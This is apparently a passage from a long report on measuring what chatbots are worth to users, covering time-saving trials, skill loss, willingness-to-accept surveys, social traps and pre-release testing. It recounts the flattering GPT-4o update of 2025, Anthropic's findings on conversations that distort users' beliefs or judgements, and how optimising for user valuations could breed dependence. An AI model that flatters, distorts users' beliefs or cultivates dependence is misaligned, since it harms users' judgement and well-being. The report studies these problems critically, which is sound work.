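Much of the evidence on saved time comes from asking people how much they saved, and their answers can be badly wrong. In early 2025, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, ran a trial with 16 experienced programmers who maintained open-source software. The programmers listed 246 tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly assigned whether they could use AI for each one. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a plausible range from 2% to 39% longer. Yet the programmers believed that AI had made them faster, and overestimated its benefit by about 40 percentage points.

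That result describes the tools of early 2025. METR (2026) repeated the experiment from August 2025 with newer tools and 57 programmers. With AI, tasks took 18% less time among programmers who had taken part before (with a range from 38% less to 9% more) and 4% less among new recruits (15% less to 9% more). METR thinks both figures understate the true speedup, because some programmers refused to join if they had to do half of their work without AI, and 30% to 50% of participants held back tasks they did not want to do without it. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 without it. As in the experiments that paid people to stop using ChatGPT, the people who would lose the most by giving up AI were the least likely to appear in the data.

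Newer tools also make time spent harder to interpret. A programmer can give a job to an AI agent, which carries out a series of steps without supervision, and do something else while it runs. A diary with one activity for each quarter of an hour cannot record both. METR found its time records unreliable for people who ran several agents at once.

METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers in early 2026 and asked about speed and value separately. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on the question's wording. The difference arises partly because people take on tasks they would otherwise have skipped. Suppose a researcher uses AI to build a chart in one hour that would have taken ten by hand. She may report saving nine hours, but if the chart is worth only two hours of her time, she would not have made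 it without AI, and her gain is one hour. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier trial, reported the smallest gains of any group.

METR also asked respondents what they would give up to keep AI tools at work for a month, and the median answer was 29% of their salary. METR considers this weak evidence because employers receive much of the value of faster work and most salaries had to be estimated from respondents' employers and locations. The answers also varied widely, and some people offered more than their estimated pay.

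Even an accurate record of time spent on a task can mislead if it ends too early. According to *Counting the Bandages* (2026), "some of what looks like saved time is moved time", from writing to checking, or from the user to whoever later finds the mistake. The paper models a worker who trusts an AI tool too much, as if it made errors *m* times less often than it does. She checks less and appears to work faster, but loses *κ*(*m* − 1 − ln *m*) minutes once missed errors are counted, where *κ* is the average time needed to find an error when there is one. If *κ* is 10 minutes and she thinks the tool is three times as reliable as it is, she loses about 9 minutes.

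The paper proposes measuring errors in the finished work as well as the time saved, and calculating how much an error would have to cost to cancel out the tool's benefit. If a chatbot saves Maya 20 minutes on each set of accounts, worth $5 at her wage, but leaves one extra mistake in every ten sets, she benefits only if a mistake costs her less than $50. If her client pays for the mistakes instead, Maya still gains $5 per set, and neither her diary nor her browsing history will show the client's loss.

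## What a user's own valuation leaves out: lost skill and pressure from others

When Maya asks for $30 to go a month without chatbots, she can count only the effects she knows about, and she may not know that she is getting worse at accounting. She also assumes her classmates will keep their chatbots, so part of the $30 may compensate her for being the only one without. Lost skill and pressure from others can both raise WTA, although neither is a benefit.

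### Performance after the AI is gone

Researchers can detect lost skill by letting people work with AI, taking it away, and comparing them with people who never had it. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three such experiments with a total of 1,222 Americans.

In the first experiment, participants worked through 12 fraction problems, and a randomly chosen group had a chatbot in a sidebar. The researchers had given the chatbot all the answers, so a participant could type "answer?" and copy the reply. They then removed it without warning, and both groups tried three more problems unaided. Participants could skip any problem, and because there was no penalty for a wrong answer, Liu and colleagues counted skipping as giving up. The second experiment repeated the first with a test beforehand, and the third used reading-comprehension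 questions.

| Unaided problems | People analysed | Solved: AI group / others | Skipped: AI group / others | Effect on solving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 307 | 57% / 73% | 20% / 11% | −0.42 SD |
| Fractions, with a test beforehand | 585 | 71% / 77% | 10% / 7% | −0.19 SD |
| Reading | 168 | 76% / 89% | 8% / 1% | −0.42 SD |

The first result is probably too large. Liu and colleagues excluded people who had solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but someone who couldn't do fractions could reach three by copying from the chatbot. The exclusions removed a quarter of the comparison group and only 3% of the AI group, so more weak participants stayed in the AI group. The second experiment fixed this by testing everyone before the chatbot appeared, and the effect fell by more than half. The difference in skipping in that experiment could be due to chance.

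The harm was concentrated among people who let the chatbot do the work. In the second experiment, 61% of the AI group said they had mostly asked for answers, and they solved 65% of the final problems. The 27% who had asked for hints or explanations solved 76%, about the same as the 77% solved by the comparison group, which had no chatbot. But participants chose how to use the chatbot, so the gap may partly reflect differences between the people themselves. The 12% who had the chatbot but never used it solved 89%, probably because they were more able or more motivated to begin with. Similar differences could explain part of the low score among people who asked for answers.

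It is also unclear whether anyone lost a skill. The comparison group practised on all the earlier problems, so the AI group may simply have missed that practice. Liu and colleagues suggest that instant answers also change people's sense of how long a problem should take, which makes unaided work feel harder. That feeling might pass within the hour. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026), which reviews these and similar experiments, cautions that they do not by themselves show lasting skill loss.

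The same review describes a study of doctors in several centres who already had the skill. Before the centres introduced AI, the doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4% of colonoscopies. Afterwards, they found them in 22.4% of the colonoscopies they did without AI. Other things may have changed at the same time, so this is a reason for concern but not proof that AI caused the decline.

### Students who learned more with AI

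Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, found the opposite effect among 211 undergraduates at Middlebury College in Vermont. Each student had up to 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and write an essay of about 500 words on it. A randomly chosen half could use ChatGPT or any other AI tool. Everyone then took a short test, and about a week later took another test and wrote a second essay, all without AI.

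Students with AI access scored 6.7 percentage points higher on the first test (0.27 SD). They were also more likely to cheat on that test, which could explain up to about a third of the gain. A week later they were still ahead by 5.1 points (0.27 SD). Their first essays were hardly better than the other students', but their second essays, which they wrote unaided, were clearer (0.30 SD) and more relevant to the question (0.26 SD).

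Contractor and Reyes used the chat logs to separate students who mostly asked for explanations from those who mostly asked for text. The table compares each group with students who had no AI.

| Main use of AI | Share of AI users | First essay, with AI | Second essay, without AI | First test | Second test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explanations | 49% | +0.05 SD | +0.22 SD | +0.44 SD | +0.29 SD |
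| Finished text | 32% | +0.54 SD | +0.02 SD | +0.33 SD | +0.19 SD |

Students who had the chatbot write for them produced much better essays, but the advantage disappeared when they no longer had the chatbot. The groups were small, and each of the second-session figures could be due to chance. As in the fractions experiment, students also chose how to use AI.

The two teams' results differ partly because the students had more reason to learn. They knew they would be tested, and correct answers earned them tickets in a cash lottery. Liu's participants were paid the same however well they did, and weren't warned that they would lose access to the chatbot. Contractor and Reyes also gathered estimates from 13 randomised experiments on AI and learning. The average effect was a gain of 0.18 SD, but losses were common where AI could do the practice for the learner. For example, high-school students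 who practised maths with an ordinary chatbot later scored 0.19 SD lower on an exam they took without it.

Students who learn more with AI in 35 minutes of study may not learn more over a term. Contractor and Reyes point out that many students use AI to save time, and someone who learns a little faster but studies half as long will probably know less.

Users sometimes estimated these effects accurately. Students who had used AI thought it had raised their scores by 4 points on average, close to the true 5, while students without access thought it would have raised theirs by 25. Experience had made the students more accurate, but METR's programmers still thought AI had sped them up after it had slowed them down. The students had also just taken a test, whereas Maya's ordinary week with a chatbot doesn't test what she can do without it.

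### Why lost skill raises WTA

WTA measures the difference between a month with the product and a month without it. If a user becomes worse at working alone, the month without it gets worse, and she asks for more money to give up the product. This can happen even if she doesn't know she has lost any skill, as long as she notices that the work would be hard to do by herself.

*Skill erosion, individual memory and the reversibility of AI adoption* (Lambiotte, 2026) models this mechanism mathematically. In the model, the value of work done alone equals the person's skill, which fades while they rely on AI and returns with practice. The value of AI-assisted work doesn't depend on their skill. Lambiotte doesn't discuss WTA, but the model implies how it would change. Suppose a bookkeeper's monthly work is worth $100 by hand and $110 with AI, and he loses half of his skill with each year of use.

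| Time with AI | Month with AI | Month without AI | WTA | Gain over never having adopted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | $110 | $100 | $10 | $10 |
| One year | $110 | $50 | $60 | $10 |
| Two years | $110 | $25 | $85 | $10 |
| Two years, and the price rises by $30 | $80 | $25 | $55 | −$20 |

A survey would show the bookkeeper's surplus growing more than eightfold in two years, while his actual gain stayed at $10. After the price rise, he would be worse off than if he had never started using the tool, but he would still ask for $55 to stop. This resembles the earlier example of a habit, except that he feels no urge to use the tool.

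If a chatbot could solve every problem in the fractions experiment, people who had never used it would solve 23 fewer problems in 100 without it, and people who had just used it would solve 29 fewer. On that basis, the second group should ask for about a quarter more to give it up.

A user who notices the decline has a reason to ask for less, because a month off would let him recover some skill. When AI teaches people something, WTA instead understates the benefit. If Maya learned accounting from her chatbot, she would need the chatbot less and her WTA would fall, just as the Mexican women could stop opening a therapy app that had helped them.

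Losing a skill isn't always a harm. The bookkeeper keeps his $10 gain as long as the tool works and stays cheap, and few people would pay to regain the ability to do long division. The loss matters if the bookkeeper has to work without the tool, check its output, or learn something that builds on the skill. Liu and colleagues make the last point about fractions, which pupils need before they can learn algebra.

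### Valuing TikTok for oneself and for everyone

Pressure from others distorts WTA even when people know exactly how a product affects them. Someone may use a social media platform mainly because her friends do and she would be left out if she quit alone. *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2024; journal version 2025) describes a way to measure this pressure. The four economists asked American college students who used TikTok or Instagram to value a four-week break from the platform in three steps.

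1. The student alone deactivates her account, and everyone else carries on. She states what she would accept through a series of offers that narrow her answer to a $20 range.
2. The researchers ask all participating students at her university to deactivate for money. She states what she would accept to join them.
3. She decides whether to deactivate the accounts of all participating students, including her own. If she would do so for nothing, further offers establish how much money she would turn down to make it happen.

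| Average value to users | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Own account, while others stay | $55 | $47 |
| Own account, while others leave | $39 | $37 |
| The platform, compared with nobody at the university using it | −$24 | −$6 |
| Users for whom the last value was negative | 60% | 46% |

The $55 and the −$24 differ because they compare using TikTok with different alternatives. The average user would need $55 to go without TikTok for a month while her friends kept using it, but she is $24 worse off in an ordinary month than if nobody at the university used it. Being the only one without it is therefore $79 worse for her than nobody having it. Bursztyn and colleagues call this a product market trap, in which people buy or use something only because others do, and would prefer that nobody had it.

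TikTok is less valuable to a student when fewer of her friends use it, but it is still worth $39 to a student whose classmates have mostly left. Bursztyn and colleagues suggest that some students like being among the few with access. If so, persuading most people to quit would not end the trap, because each student would be tempted to return.

Dislike of technology companies, or of other people staring at their phones, could also produce negative values. To test this, the economists ran the same procedure with map and navigation apps, which people use without caring much who else does. The value of those apps stayed large and positive in the third step. This result also makes it unlikely that the wording alone made the social media values negative.

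The students who took part differed from other users. Only 57% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users were willing to join a deactivation study. Among Instagram users, 39% of those who refused to join said they would prefer a world without the platform, compared with 57% of those who agreed to. The averages are probably too negative for students as a whole, though a large minority of those who refused seem to feel trapped too. For Instagram, even the median participant put a positive value ($10) on the platform's existence.

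### Parents and AI for teenagers

*Social Dynamics of AI Adoption* (Bursztyn, Imas and colleagues, 2025; journal version 2026) reports experiments testing for similar pressure in the market for AI, with about 2,000 parents of teenagers in the United States, Canada and Britain. Parents stated the most they would pay for a three-month premium AI subscription, worth $60, for their child. They gave a separate answer for each of four cases, in which 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% of teenagers in their area used AI. One parent in a hundred could receive the subscription, under the Becker–DeGroot–Marschak procedure.

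Teenagers' willingness to pay rose by $1.83 for every ten-percentage-point increase in use by other teenagers. An increase in others' use from 20% to 80% raised it by about $11, or more than 60%.

The researchers told all the parents in the main experiment that AI improves writing and language work while students use it. They also told a randomly chosen half about a trial in which access to AI lowered high-school students' scores by nearly 20% when they later worked without it. These parents then expected AI to harm thinking skills, while the others still expected it to help. But their willingness to pay fell by only $0.36, and the true change could plausibly be anything from a fall of $2.55 to a rise of $1.83. Among parents told about the trial, 57% supported a rule barring all students from using AI, compared with 44% of the others.

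The economists call this a rat race. A parent may think AI will leave all children knowing less, but if her child alone went without it, he would get lower marks than the others. Among parents who favoured a ban but let their child use AI, the most common explanation was fear of the child falling behind, though only 20% gave it. Others said their child used AI only a little or outside schoolwork, or that they couldn't control it.

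Parents might also pay more when AI is popular because they take its popularity as a sign of quality. In a follow-up with 674 parents, the researchers told some that 40% of teenagers in their state used AI and told the others 80%. The two groups did not differ detectably in how good they thought the product was or in their support for a ban. This is evidence against that explanation, although the experiment could have missed a small effect.

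The amount of $1.83 is less certain than the direction of the effect. The researchers promised to use whichever of the four cases was closest to the actual share of teenagers using AI. That share was above 70% nearly everywhere, so parents' answers for the 20% and 40% cases had almost no chance of counting, though parents seem to have thought they might. Seeing all four cases side by side may also have led parents to name a higher price for each. Half of the people who tried the comprehension question failed it and could not continue.

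### Whether answers about a ban are cheap talk

Economists call a statement cheap talk when making it has no direct consequences for the speaker. Saying that nobody should have a product is easy, especially for someone who will never have to give it up. People readily say such things. An October 2023 version of the social media paper reports that in a survey with nothing at stake, 91% of iPhone owners said they would prefer Apple to release a new model every other year instead of every year.

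The TikTok study met this objection by requiring students who wanted everyone off the platform to turn down payments to show how much they wanted it. The researchers would carry out the plan only if they recruited two thirds of the students at a university, and they never came close. Their recruitment panel covered about 7% of undergraduates at the average college in the sample. Bursztyn and colleagues concede that their wording may have come near the boundary of deception. The credibility of the answers depends on what students believed, and Instagram users put the chance of a mass deactivation at about 45%. Those who thought it more likely valued the platform even more negatively, the opposite of what one would expect if the negative answers were not meant seriously.

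Parents had no money at stake when they answered the question about a ban. Bursztyn and colleagues can point out that support for a ban rose with news of harm but not with the number of other users, so parents were at least responding to the content. But the news may have changed their answers about a ban, and not their bids for the subscription, simply because the answers cost them nothing. A parent who wanted to please the researchers could oppose AI when asked about a ban and still bid honestly for the subscription.

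The Instagram study gives a rough idea of how much people exaggerate when no money is involved. Of the users who agreed to take part, 57% said they would prefer a world without Instagram, while 46% of the main sample valued it negatively when money was involved. If parents overstated their support for a ban by the same 11 points, about 46% of those who had heard the news would really want one. A better test would ask parents at one school to choose between a term without AI for the whole class and various sums of money.

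### Models of collectively harmful adoption

Several theoretical papers describe other ways that AI use could make sense for each person but leave everyone worse off. In Baumann, Akçay and Plotkin (2026), *Generative artificial intelligence reduces social welfare through model collapse*, people work in pairs and share the benefit of what they produce. AI saves each user effort, but its quality falls as more people use it, because new models learn from the output of old ones. In one example, AI makes everyone 0.5 units better off if quality holds up. If quality falls steeply, half the population ends up using AI and everyone is 0.25 units worse off than before. Each user saves 0.5 in effort and loses 0.5 from the poorer result, but ignores the 0.5 that her partner also loses.

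The harm depends entirely on the assumed decline in quality. So far, AI models have improved greatly while their use has spread.

Lambiotte's model doesn't need that assumption. In it, skilled workers adopt AI once it is worth more than their own work. With the paper's standard settings, they go back to working without AI only if its value falls below about a third of the value of skilled work, because anyone who gives it up starts with almost no skill. The threshold depends on how fast people relearn. The model also assumes that people copy whoever is doing well at the moment and never plan ahead, so giving up AI might be easier in real life than in the model.

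*Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* (2026) presents a model in which people who work things out also add to shared knowledge, including the knowledge AI draws on. Accurate AI advice gives each person less reason to make that effort, so shared knowledge shrinks. The size of the problem depends on how much less effort people make as AI improves. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) applies similar reasoning to companies, which automate jobs without counting the customers their rivals lose as a result.

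None of these models measures what is happening now. They show which facts would matter, such as how quickly people regain a lost skill.

### Whether adult chatbot users are trapped

Nobody seems to have tried the three-step procedure with adult chatbot users. The parents study comes closest, but it did not put a value on removing AI for everyone, and it was about schoolchildren whose marks depend partly on how others do.

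Much of what adults do with chatbots is more like using a map than using TikTok. The answer to Maya's question about her medicines was worth as much to her whether or not anyone else had a chatbot. The same is true of a recipe, a translated letter or a spreadsheet formula for a household budget. For these uses, WTA needs no correction for pressure from others.

The correction matters where people compete. Suppose $10 of Maya's $30 is for the time a chatbot saves her on coursework, and $20 is for the drop in class rank she would suffer if she alone gave it up. If the whole class gave up chatbots, the rankings would stay the same and she would lose only the $10. Her WTA is three times her benefit, but she is not in a trap, because she is still better off than if chatbots did not exist. Job applicants who use AI to write cover letters may be in the same position, since each saves an hour even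 though their chances are no better once everyone does it.

A trap also requires some harm that grows when everyone uses the product, and lost skill could be that harm. If using the chatbot makes Maya lose $15 worth of accounting knowledge each month, she would be $5 better off in a class without chatbots. But unless she had noticed the loss, she would still ask for $30 to stop alone and $10 for the whole class to stop, so the three-step procedure would not reveal it. Asking people to value a product's removal for everyone corrects for pressure from others, but not for effects they don't know about.

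The size of the correction is unknown for adults in general. If a third of the average American user's $124.50 a month were compensation for falling behind others, the estimated national surplus would drop from $172 billion a year to about $115 billion. The correction could also raise the estimate. Someone without a chatbot may benefit because his doctor, accountant or colleague has one, and he would lose that benefit if nobody had one. His own WTA leaves out this benefit, so the usual measure would be too low for him.

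## Whether AI companies could use these measures to judge their models

An AI company could run many of the missing experiments more easily than a university could. It can give randomly chosen users different versions of a model, it already has their usage logs, and it can close the accounts of people who accept money to stop using the product. Yet when OpenAI explained in 2025 how it decides whether to release a new version, the user evidence it described was ratings, preferences and usage.

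### Stated aims and published measurements

OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) is the clearest statement of aims. The company wrote that it cared less about time spent or clicks than about whether people leave having done what they came for, and that spending less time in the product is often a sign that it worked. The only usage measure it named was whether people return each day, week or month, which it treated as a sign that ChatGPT is useful. By that measure, the Mexican women who got better and stopped opening their therapy app would count against the app. People also return to services they don't think well of. *Low-quality content never dented Meta's ad numbers, Horwitz tells BBC* (Rijo, 2026) describes an internal memo according to which Meta's users distrusted the company but kept logging in.

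The Model Spec, a public document, is OpenAI's fullest account of how its models should behave. In October 2026 the company reorganised it around five values, as it explained in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. Models should be faithful to what people intend, keep harm to a minimum, be honest and open, support human agency and act with care. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) says that facilitating human agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves.

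*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage that criticises any model that "optimizes for immediate approval". The model should consider how a user might respond if shown consequences they had overlooked or given a chance to think more carefully, but it should not treat that prediction as the user's decision. If Maya is still talking to the model at eleven at night, it may remind her of what she wanted at noon, but she decides whether to continue.

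A company can check whether a model follows such rules by reading transcripts, but whether the rules benefit users depends on what happens afterwards. A model could respect Maya's agency in every reply, and she might still learn no accounting. OpenAI also said that its models do not yet fully meet the new Spec, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026), a Chinese report based on a Reuters story.

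OpenAI and Anthropic have also published some measurements related to well-being. After releasing GPT-5 in August 2025, OpenAI analysed a sample of conversations and estimated that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania and 0.15% showed heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) puts the first group at 560,000 people, so the second would be about 1.2 million. Anthropic has counted conversations that could undermine a user's judgement. Google DeepMind has published trials such as its five-day study of relationship advice. The large deactivation experiment that Meta helped to run concerned Facebook and Instagram, not chatbots.

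OpenAI and Anthropic could track how often they find signs of harm from one release to the next. But a model that refused to discuss anything personal would score almost perfectly on this measure.

### The flattering update to GPT-4o

In late April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. The new version flattered users so heavily that the company began withdrawing it within days. When one user mockingly proposed a café for soggy cereal, the chatbot replied that the idea "has potential".

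User approval had influenced the update twice, first in training, the stage in which a company scores a model's replies and adjusts the model to make high-scoring replies more likely. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the effect of the main score, which had been limiting flattery.

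The second time was when OpenAI chose which version to release. It runs A/B tests, in which it tries promising versions on a small number of users and compares thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users preferred the responses of a version known internally as HH and were more likely to come back to it daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone said HH felt off. OpenAI had no specific test for flattery in its release checks, and it released the update because the users who tried it had liked it. It later called this the wrong decision.

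Neither ratings nor return visits therefore served as a warning, although three months later OpenAI still described return visits as a sign of usefulness. The complaints after the release came from the most vocal users, so they don't prove that the typical user disliked the update. They also don't show whether the update made anyone's life worse, and none of the tests OpenAI described had measured that.

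In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and promised to weigh long-term satisfaction heavily. This should help with faults that annoy people over time. It may help less with flattery, because participants in the three-week flattery trial kept preferring the flattering version while becoming less satisfied with the people around them.

### How users rated disempowering conversations

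Anthropic's data show a similar problem in ordinary conversations. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. They looked for conversations that could disempower users by distorting their beliefs about reality, replacing their own value judgements, or leading them to actions that don't fit their values. In one common pattern, Claude wrote complete messages for people to send to a partner or relative.

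A language model graded each conversation as none, mild, moderate or severe. Anthropic reports severe grades in about 1 in 1,300 conversations for distorted beliefs, 1 in 2,100 for value judgements and 1 in 6,000 for actions. Moderate or severe cases made up around 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but less than 1% of those about software. More than 95% of the model's grades were within one level of a human's, but a grader that called everything mild would also be within one level of every human grade except severe.

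To find out what users thought, Sharma and colleagues graded more than 500,000 other conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down.

| What the conversation contained | Share of thumbs-up compared with the average |
|---|---|
| Moderate or severe potential for any of the three distortions | Higher |
| Signs that the user had adopted a false belief | Higher |
| Signs that the user had acted against their own values or adopted a judgement that was not their own | Lower |

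People seem to like these conversations until they regret the result, and those who come to believe something false may never regret it. The method partly explains the low ratings in the last row. Regret was one of the signs the grader looked for, and someone who has just told Claude that "it wasn't me" is unlikely to click thumbs-up. People who click the buttons may also differ from other users. A high rating doesn't show that the same person would have disliked a reply that pushed back. Some people may want to hand over a decision, which Sharma and colleagues accept as a possible explanation.

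They also tested a preference model, which companies train on people's choices between replies and then use to score a new model's replies. For each of 360 prompts designed to invite disempowering answers, they generated up to 32 replies and picked the one that scored highest. Picking from more replies barely changed the share of disempowering answers. So the preference model was less skewed than the raw ratings, but training a model to score well on it would not have removed the disempowering answers.

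### A test before release

The methods in the earlier sections could be combined into a test that takes about three months.

1. The company recruits users who agree to take part in a study with surveys and possible payments. It randomly assigns each of them the current model or a candidate to replace it, and keeps them on that version on all their devices.
2. For eight weeks it records messages, minutes, return visits and ratings as usual.
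3. It then offers a random half of each group a fixed sum to go without the product for a month, closes the accounts of those who accept, and pays them.
4. The other half keep their version for four more weeks. They then answer questions about mood, loneliness and relationships, report how their tasks turned out, and do a short exercise without AI.
5. The company ranks the versions on each measure and compares the results with the ranking by engagement.

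The second half needs to be separate because people who have spent a month without the product can't show how it affects those who use it. Everyone assigned to a version must stay in the analysis, even people who hardly open it. Otherwise, a version that drives away its unhappiest users would look better because those users would no longer be counted.

The best single offer is one that about half of users would accept, because a change in the model's value to users then alters the most decisions. But responses to it provide little information about the small group who would refuse $500 and who account for most of the estimated national surplus. A candidate model that helped this group a great deal and everyone else slightly would look barely better than the current one. Adding some high offers would help, but would require more participants.

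The offer should cover only the company's own product, since the company can't stop anyone from using a rival's. People will ask for less to give up one product than to give up all chatbots, as Maya did when she asked for $3 rather than $30. This doesn't matter when comparing versions of the product, because both groups can turn to the same rivals.

### How many people the test needs

The number of people required in each group is approximately:

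- *n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / *d*² = 15.7 / *d*²

Here *d* is the true difference between the versions in standard deviations. The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5% when the versions are equally good. The 0.84 gives the test 80% power, so it would detect a real difference of size *d* four times out of five. For a difference of 0.1 SD, *n* is about 1,570. It is the same for a 5-point change in the share of people who accept an offer, if that share is near 50%, because a yes-or-no answer then has a standard deviation of 50 points.

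| Difference in SD | Change in acceptance | People per group | Effect of similar size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 10 points | 390 | Flattery's effect on satisfaction with other people |
| 0.10 | 5 points | 1,570 | Fall in loneliness after two weeks without AI |
| 0.06 | 3 points | 4,360 | Improvement in mood after leaving Facebook |
| 0.02 | 1 point | 39,200 | A 10% rise in the median valuation |

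A survey of a few hundred people per group might therefore have detected the effect of a flattering update like HH, if that effect was as large as the one in the flattery trial.

The payment offers are much less sensitive to changes in value than they seem. In the chatbot survey of March 2026, valuations varied so widely that a large change in value moved few people from yes to no. With the same spread, by this reference's calculation, the median valuation would have to rise by 63%, for example from $25 to $41, to lower acceptance by 5 percentage points. Few updates are likely to raise it that much. Detecting a 10% rise would take about 40,000 people per group. Real offers for a single product might produce a narrower spread, so a small pilot would help a company choose its sample size.

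The company could afford even the larger test. If it offered $25 to 1,570 people in each of two groups and half accepted, it would pay about $39,000. With 40,000 people per group, it would pay $1 million. Carrying out only one offer in ten would reduce that to about $100,000, but people would have less reason to answer carefully. Paying $20 to each of 3,140 survey participants would add about $63,000. Some people would drop out. If a fifth did, the company would have to start with about 1,960 per group to finish with 1,570. It would also have to check that dropout was similar in both groups.

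Time is a bigger obstacle, because the test takes twelve weeks and OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in the model's first year, or roughly one every ten weeks. A company could release an update after its usual checks, keep some users on the old version so that the test could continue, and withdraw the update if the results were bad, but it would then learn about slow harms only after most users had been exposed to them. It could instead reserve the full test for changes to personality, memory or default behaviour, which seem the most likely to affect people's relationships and habits.

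### Choosing a release and training a model

Training requires a score for every reply. At the 2025 average of 26 messages a week, a user's decision on a $25 offer after eight weeks would reflect about 200 replies. The company could not tell whether the user refused the money because of one reply about a medicine or because of fifty late-night conversations. It would also learn of each decision months after the replies that the decision reflected.

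To decide whether to release a model, a company only needs to compare groups of users, and random assignment makes that comparison fair even if nobody knows which replies made the difference. The test could also help a company set up its training. OpenAI's developers, for example, had to decide how much weight to give users' thumbs ratings compared with other scores. They could train one version with a low weight and another with a high weight, then see which version's users were better off after three months.

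A company could still score each reply by training a second model to predict, from a conversation, whether the user will later refuse the payment. It could then reward replies that raise the prediction. Sharma and colleagues recommend research on training that takes account of users' long-term outcomes, and such a predictor would be one way to do it. But training could produce replies that raise the prediction without helping anyone, and it would produce far more of them than choosing between two finished versions could.

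### Goodhart's law and dependence

This weakness is an example of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to become unreliable once people make it a target. Exam results, for instance, are a fair guide to what pupils know until teachers start teaching only what is in the exam.

A model can raise WTA by making life with the product better or life without it worse. Suppose a month without any assistant was worth $100 to a user before he tried one, and two versions would affect him as follows.

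| | A month with it | A month after losing it | WTA | Gain over never having used one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version A | $112 | $100 | $12 | $12 |
| Version B | $104 | $85 | $19 | $4 |

Version A explains its work, so he can manage without it. Version B does everything for him and has become his main confidant. A company that chose by WTA would release B, although he is $8 a month better off with A. The company could make him dependent without anyone there intending to, just by building several versions and keeping the one with the highest WTA.

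Users' reaction to GPT-4o's retirement suggests how strong such attachments can be. Fortune (2026) reported that users were in revolt over OpenAI's plan to shut the model down that February, partly because its replacement seemed cold. Only 0.1% of ChatGPT users still chose it each day, perhaps 100,000 people. Many of them would presumably have refused to give it up even for a lot of money. The model may have been good for some of them, but their refusals would not show which ones. The same could happen with relationship-seeking models, since people can grow more attached to them while enjoying them less.

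To choose between two versions of a model, a company needs only the first column of the table, because life without an assistant is the same baseline for both. The surveys and the exercise in the fourth step measure that column more directly than the payment offers do, though not in dollars. A company could also let people try both versions and ask what they would pay for each, but in PRISM-X such bids closely followed people's ratings, so they could well favour flattery too.

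Choosing the version with the highest score also exaggerates success, even when no users are dependent. If a company tested five equally good versions on 1,570 people each, chance alone would put the winner's refusal rate about 1.5 percentage points above the average. Repeating the test on new users would remove this error but not the one caused by dependence, because version B would win again.

### Remedies and their limits

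The most obvious remedy is to use several measures at once. A company could release a version only if valuations rise and neither well-being nor unaided performance falls. This rule would count against version B if that version left people lonelier or less able to work alone. But with five independent measures, each with a 5% risk of a false alarm, a harmless version would fail at least one 23% of the time.

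Missing a real harm is the more worrying error. With 1,570 people per group, the margin of error for a difference in mood is about 0.07 SD. Even if the test found no difference, the product could be doing as much harm as people escaped by leaving Facebook. To reduce the margin to 0.03 SD, the company would need about 8,500 people per group. It should decide in advance how much harm it would accept and make the test large enough to rule out anything greater.

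Measuring outcomes later also helps, because by then people have seen what came of the advice they took. In Anthropic's data, users gave conversations poor ratings when there were signs that they had acted on the advice and regretted it. Someone who has adopted a false belief would give a good rating both immediately and later, so in these cases the company needs facts that don't depend on the user's opinion, such as whether a business plan lost money. A second valuation at the end of the paid month would also help separate habit from benefit.

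A company could also keep some measures out of training and use them only to check the finished model. This works as long as the results don't guide changes to the model. If developers keep revising a model until it passes, they are in effect training it on those measures.

Outside evaluators address a different problem, which is that the company chooses how to run the study. O'Connor (2026), in *What is design bias in science, and why is Meta doing it?*, warns that a technology company can use the many choices involved in designing a study to shape the evidence about its products. An AI company could publish only true numbers and still do this by testing for two weeks instead of twelve, comparing a new model with an unusually bad old one, or asking about mood but not about loneliness. Outsiders can prevent this if they choose the design and the outcomes before anyone sees data and can publish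 whatever they find, but they still need the company to give them access.

### Whether a company would want to know

According to court filings by American school districts that are suing Meta and other social media companies, Meta stopped a study of this kind because of its results and did not publish them. In the 2020 study, called Project Mercury, Meta's researchers worked with the survey firm Nielsen to test the effects of deactivating Facebook. People who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison (Insurance Journal, *Meta Buried ‘Causal’ Evidence of Social Media Harm, Court Filings Allege*, 2025).

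According to The National's *Meta buried 'causal' evidence of social media harm, US court filings allege* (2025), Meta says it stopped the study because the method was flawed, and that it has worked diligently to make its products safer. TechSpot reports that the company had internally blamed the results on negative press about social media. This objection is scientifically reasonable, because people who have read that Facebook is bad for them may expect to feel better without it, and say that they do. But if Meta wanted the answer, it could have run a better study.

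Meta did take part in one, the far larger election experiment of the same year. The academics had the final say over the text, and the team published its finding that mood improved slightly among people who left Facebook. The two cases also differ in other ways, so they are only suggestive, but they fit the argument for deciding who controls publication before the results come in.

Measuring harm is also legally risky. Project Mercury became public because the school districts obtained Meta's internal documents, and a company that never runs such a study has no findings to hand over. Even with good evidence, a company may put its usual targets first. A former Meta data scientist testified that, because of its core metrics, the company rejected a proposal to turn on Instagram's break reminders by default (Stanciuc, 2026, *Two teens in a thousand used it. Meta kept it opt-in*).

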